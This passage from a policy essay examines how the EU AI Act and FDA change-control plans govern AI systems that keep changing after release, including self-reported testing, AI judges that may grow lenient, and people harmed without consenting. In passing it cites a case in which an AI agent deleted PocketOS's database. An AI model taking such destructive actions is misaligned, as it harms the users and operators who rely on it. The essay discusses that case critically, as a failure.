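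Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers only tests done before a system goes on sale or into use. It doesn't cover a canary release or A/B test of a product already on the market, even if the product is high-risk. A test must also be temporary and aim to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Continuous training on users' reactions doesn't fit that description.

The Act exempts research and development before release, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a live test research. Calling the test a release is an easier way to avoid them.

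### Approving changes in advance

Regulators designed their approvals for products that don't change, as *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for planned changes, because the FDA reviews them together with the original device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

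According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether people or software will make them. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what result the model must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

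One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, stays close to that of the original device. If y is the original sensitivity and z the permitted margin, then the new version passes only if

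lower confidence limit for its sensitivity > y − z.

The FDA leaves y and z blank. Suppose y is 95% and z is two percentage points, and the manufacturer tests the new version on 1,000 episodes. The new version must detect at least 945 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.1% to 95.9%. The plan could let the software miss almost seven episodes in 100 instead of five, in exchange for fewer false alarms. Anthropic made a similar trade when it added a careful second stage to auto mode's classifier, but no regulator had agreed to the margin.

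In this example, the manufacturer compares every new version with the original device, which prevents the kind of slow decline that could go unnoticed in a frequently retrained model like Composer.

The FDA then supposes that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't add this claim without a new application, because the plan didn't include it and the protocol had no test for it. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order against the manufacturer.

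### How many devices have such plans

Most AI medical devices still have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

A device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,500 AI devices by June 2026 and that devices on the market are generally locked, meaning they don't change in use. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes the updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries for those updates. But none of these accounts names an authorised device that retrains itself while doctors use it.

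The lung diagnostic Fibresolve shows how a manufacturer uses a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets as the original device for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears). The manufacturer retrained the model, locked it again, and tested it on patients whose data it had not used in training. For subgroups, however, it compared the update with the previous version. If it did this for every update, small declines in one subgroup could add up unnoticed.

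The plans have also had little to do with the kind of agent discussed here. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) noted that the FDA had not yet authorised any device based on generative AI.

### Europe's exception for planned changes

The AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change isn't a substantial modification if the developer had already planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be, and considers the FDA's plans the most developed model available.

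The bigger difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the AI Act lets developers do the conformity assessment themselves. A developer could therefore describe a wide range of future changes and judge its own description adequate. Medical devices that count as high-risk AI get an outside assessment.

European manufacturers have so far tended to avoid the problem by selling fixed models, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change control plans to the EU's medical device law as well. Such plans help only with changes a manufacturer can predict, and manufacturers often can't predict what an agent will learn from its failures.

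### No fixed failure rate

The AI Act will require developers to test high-risk systems against thresholds they choose in advance, but it doesn't set a numerical failure rate. Manufacturers need the FDA to accept their targets, but its guidance doesn't give any that apply to all devices. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) criticises existing guidelines for not defining how much a device's performance may deteriorate.

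A single number for every system would make little sense, but regulators could require each developer to state its own number and publish the results. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) goes further and suggests requiring medical systems to keep their cumulative regret within a set limit. This would be close to an error budget, because it limits a total. But a hospital could rarely calculate the regret, because it doesn't know how a patient would have fared under different treatment.

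### Who checks the developer's figures

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records. If the manufacturer later applies for something else, the FDA sees a summary of the changes made under the plan, but doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. It can still inspect the manufacturer's quality system. This arrangement is stricter than the voluntary outside audits of auto mode, because the manufacturer breaks the law if it ignores the agreed protocol. However, the arrangement relies on the manufacturer to report its own results honestly.

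Results are harder to check when another AI model grades them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA, in its guidance, asks for test data that developers have kept separate but sets no standard for validating an AI judge. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. Until there is an answer, a developer could meet its target only because the judge had become more lenient.

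Incident reports won't reliably reveal a gradual decline either. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration because it isn't a reportable event. If the alarm's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, it would miss 1,000 of every 10,000 unstable episodes instead of 500, but no single missed episode would show that anything had changed. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will monitor real use and whether they have a plan for restoring an earlier version.

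Under the AI Act, reports of serious incidents normally go to national authorities. If one company develops both a high-risk agent and the general-purpose model behind it, under the Omnibus the reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead. This could help the office notice the same fault in several countries, but only if developers recognise the incidents and report them.

### People affected without taking part

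Article 61 gives rights to people who participate in a test, but it may not cover others whom the test affects. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants for a job agree to let the hiring agent assess them, and the other 40 refuse but still compete for the job. If the agent wrongly favours some of the 60, it harms applicants who refused, and they may not know it.

These applicants have some protection. The definition of a serious incident covers harm to anyone, not just participants. The developer is liable under ordinary EU and national law for damage that the test causes, and anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority. But someone who doesn't know why they were rejected will have trouble using these protections. The authority that approves the plan could protect applicants better by asking in advance who else the test might affect.

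Medical devices raise a similar problem, because the user is often a doctor and the person at risk is the patient. The FDA wants the label to disclose the change control plan and later updates, but patients in intensive care don't read device labels. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that few patients could judge whether a device had been tested well. They depend on the hospital and the regulator to make that judgment.

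### Whether a release is an experiment on the public

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that people can learn some of a new technology's effects only by using it, so introducing it is a kind of experiment on society. Some of his conditions for doing this responsibly are also in Article 60, such as informing people, letting them withdraw, monitoring the risks, and being able to stop. Others go beyond Article 60. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the same knowledge, the experiment should grow gradually, and its risks and benefits should be fairly distributed. Those responsible should also be able to reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it.

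Many of the failures in the earlier cases would not be justified as a means of learning, because they would not meet the condition about other ways of learning. The deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, would fail both this condition and the one on fairness.

A developer who deliberately tolerates failures to improve an agent is running an experiment in the ordinary sense. One objection is that this reasoning would make almost every new product an experiment, and nobody asks for consent before releasing a new kettle. But a kettle company isn't usually trying to learn from the kettles that fail, so the developer has a much weaker excuse for not telling the people involved.

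A more serious reply is that withholding a useful system also harms people. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that approving only locked systems severely limits how much machine learning could improve patients' health. Suppose an update would raise the alarm's sensitivity from 95% to 97%, and hospitals have 50,000 unstable episodes a year. Delaying the update by a year would mean 1,000 more missed episodes.

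But the delay harms those patients only if the update is better, which the test is supposed to establish. If the update is as likely to lower sensitivity by two points as to raise it by two, releasing it immediately has no expected benefit. The argument for early release is also weaker when people have a good alternative. A programmer without a new coding agent can use the old one or write the code, while a patient whose alarm fails may not get a second chance.

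The benefits of early access are therefore a good reason to make trials faster and open them to more volunteers. They are a much weaker reason to expose people who haven't agreed to take part, especially if those people would gain nothing from the system and nobody could undo the harm.
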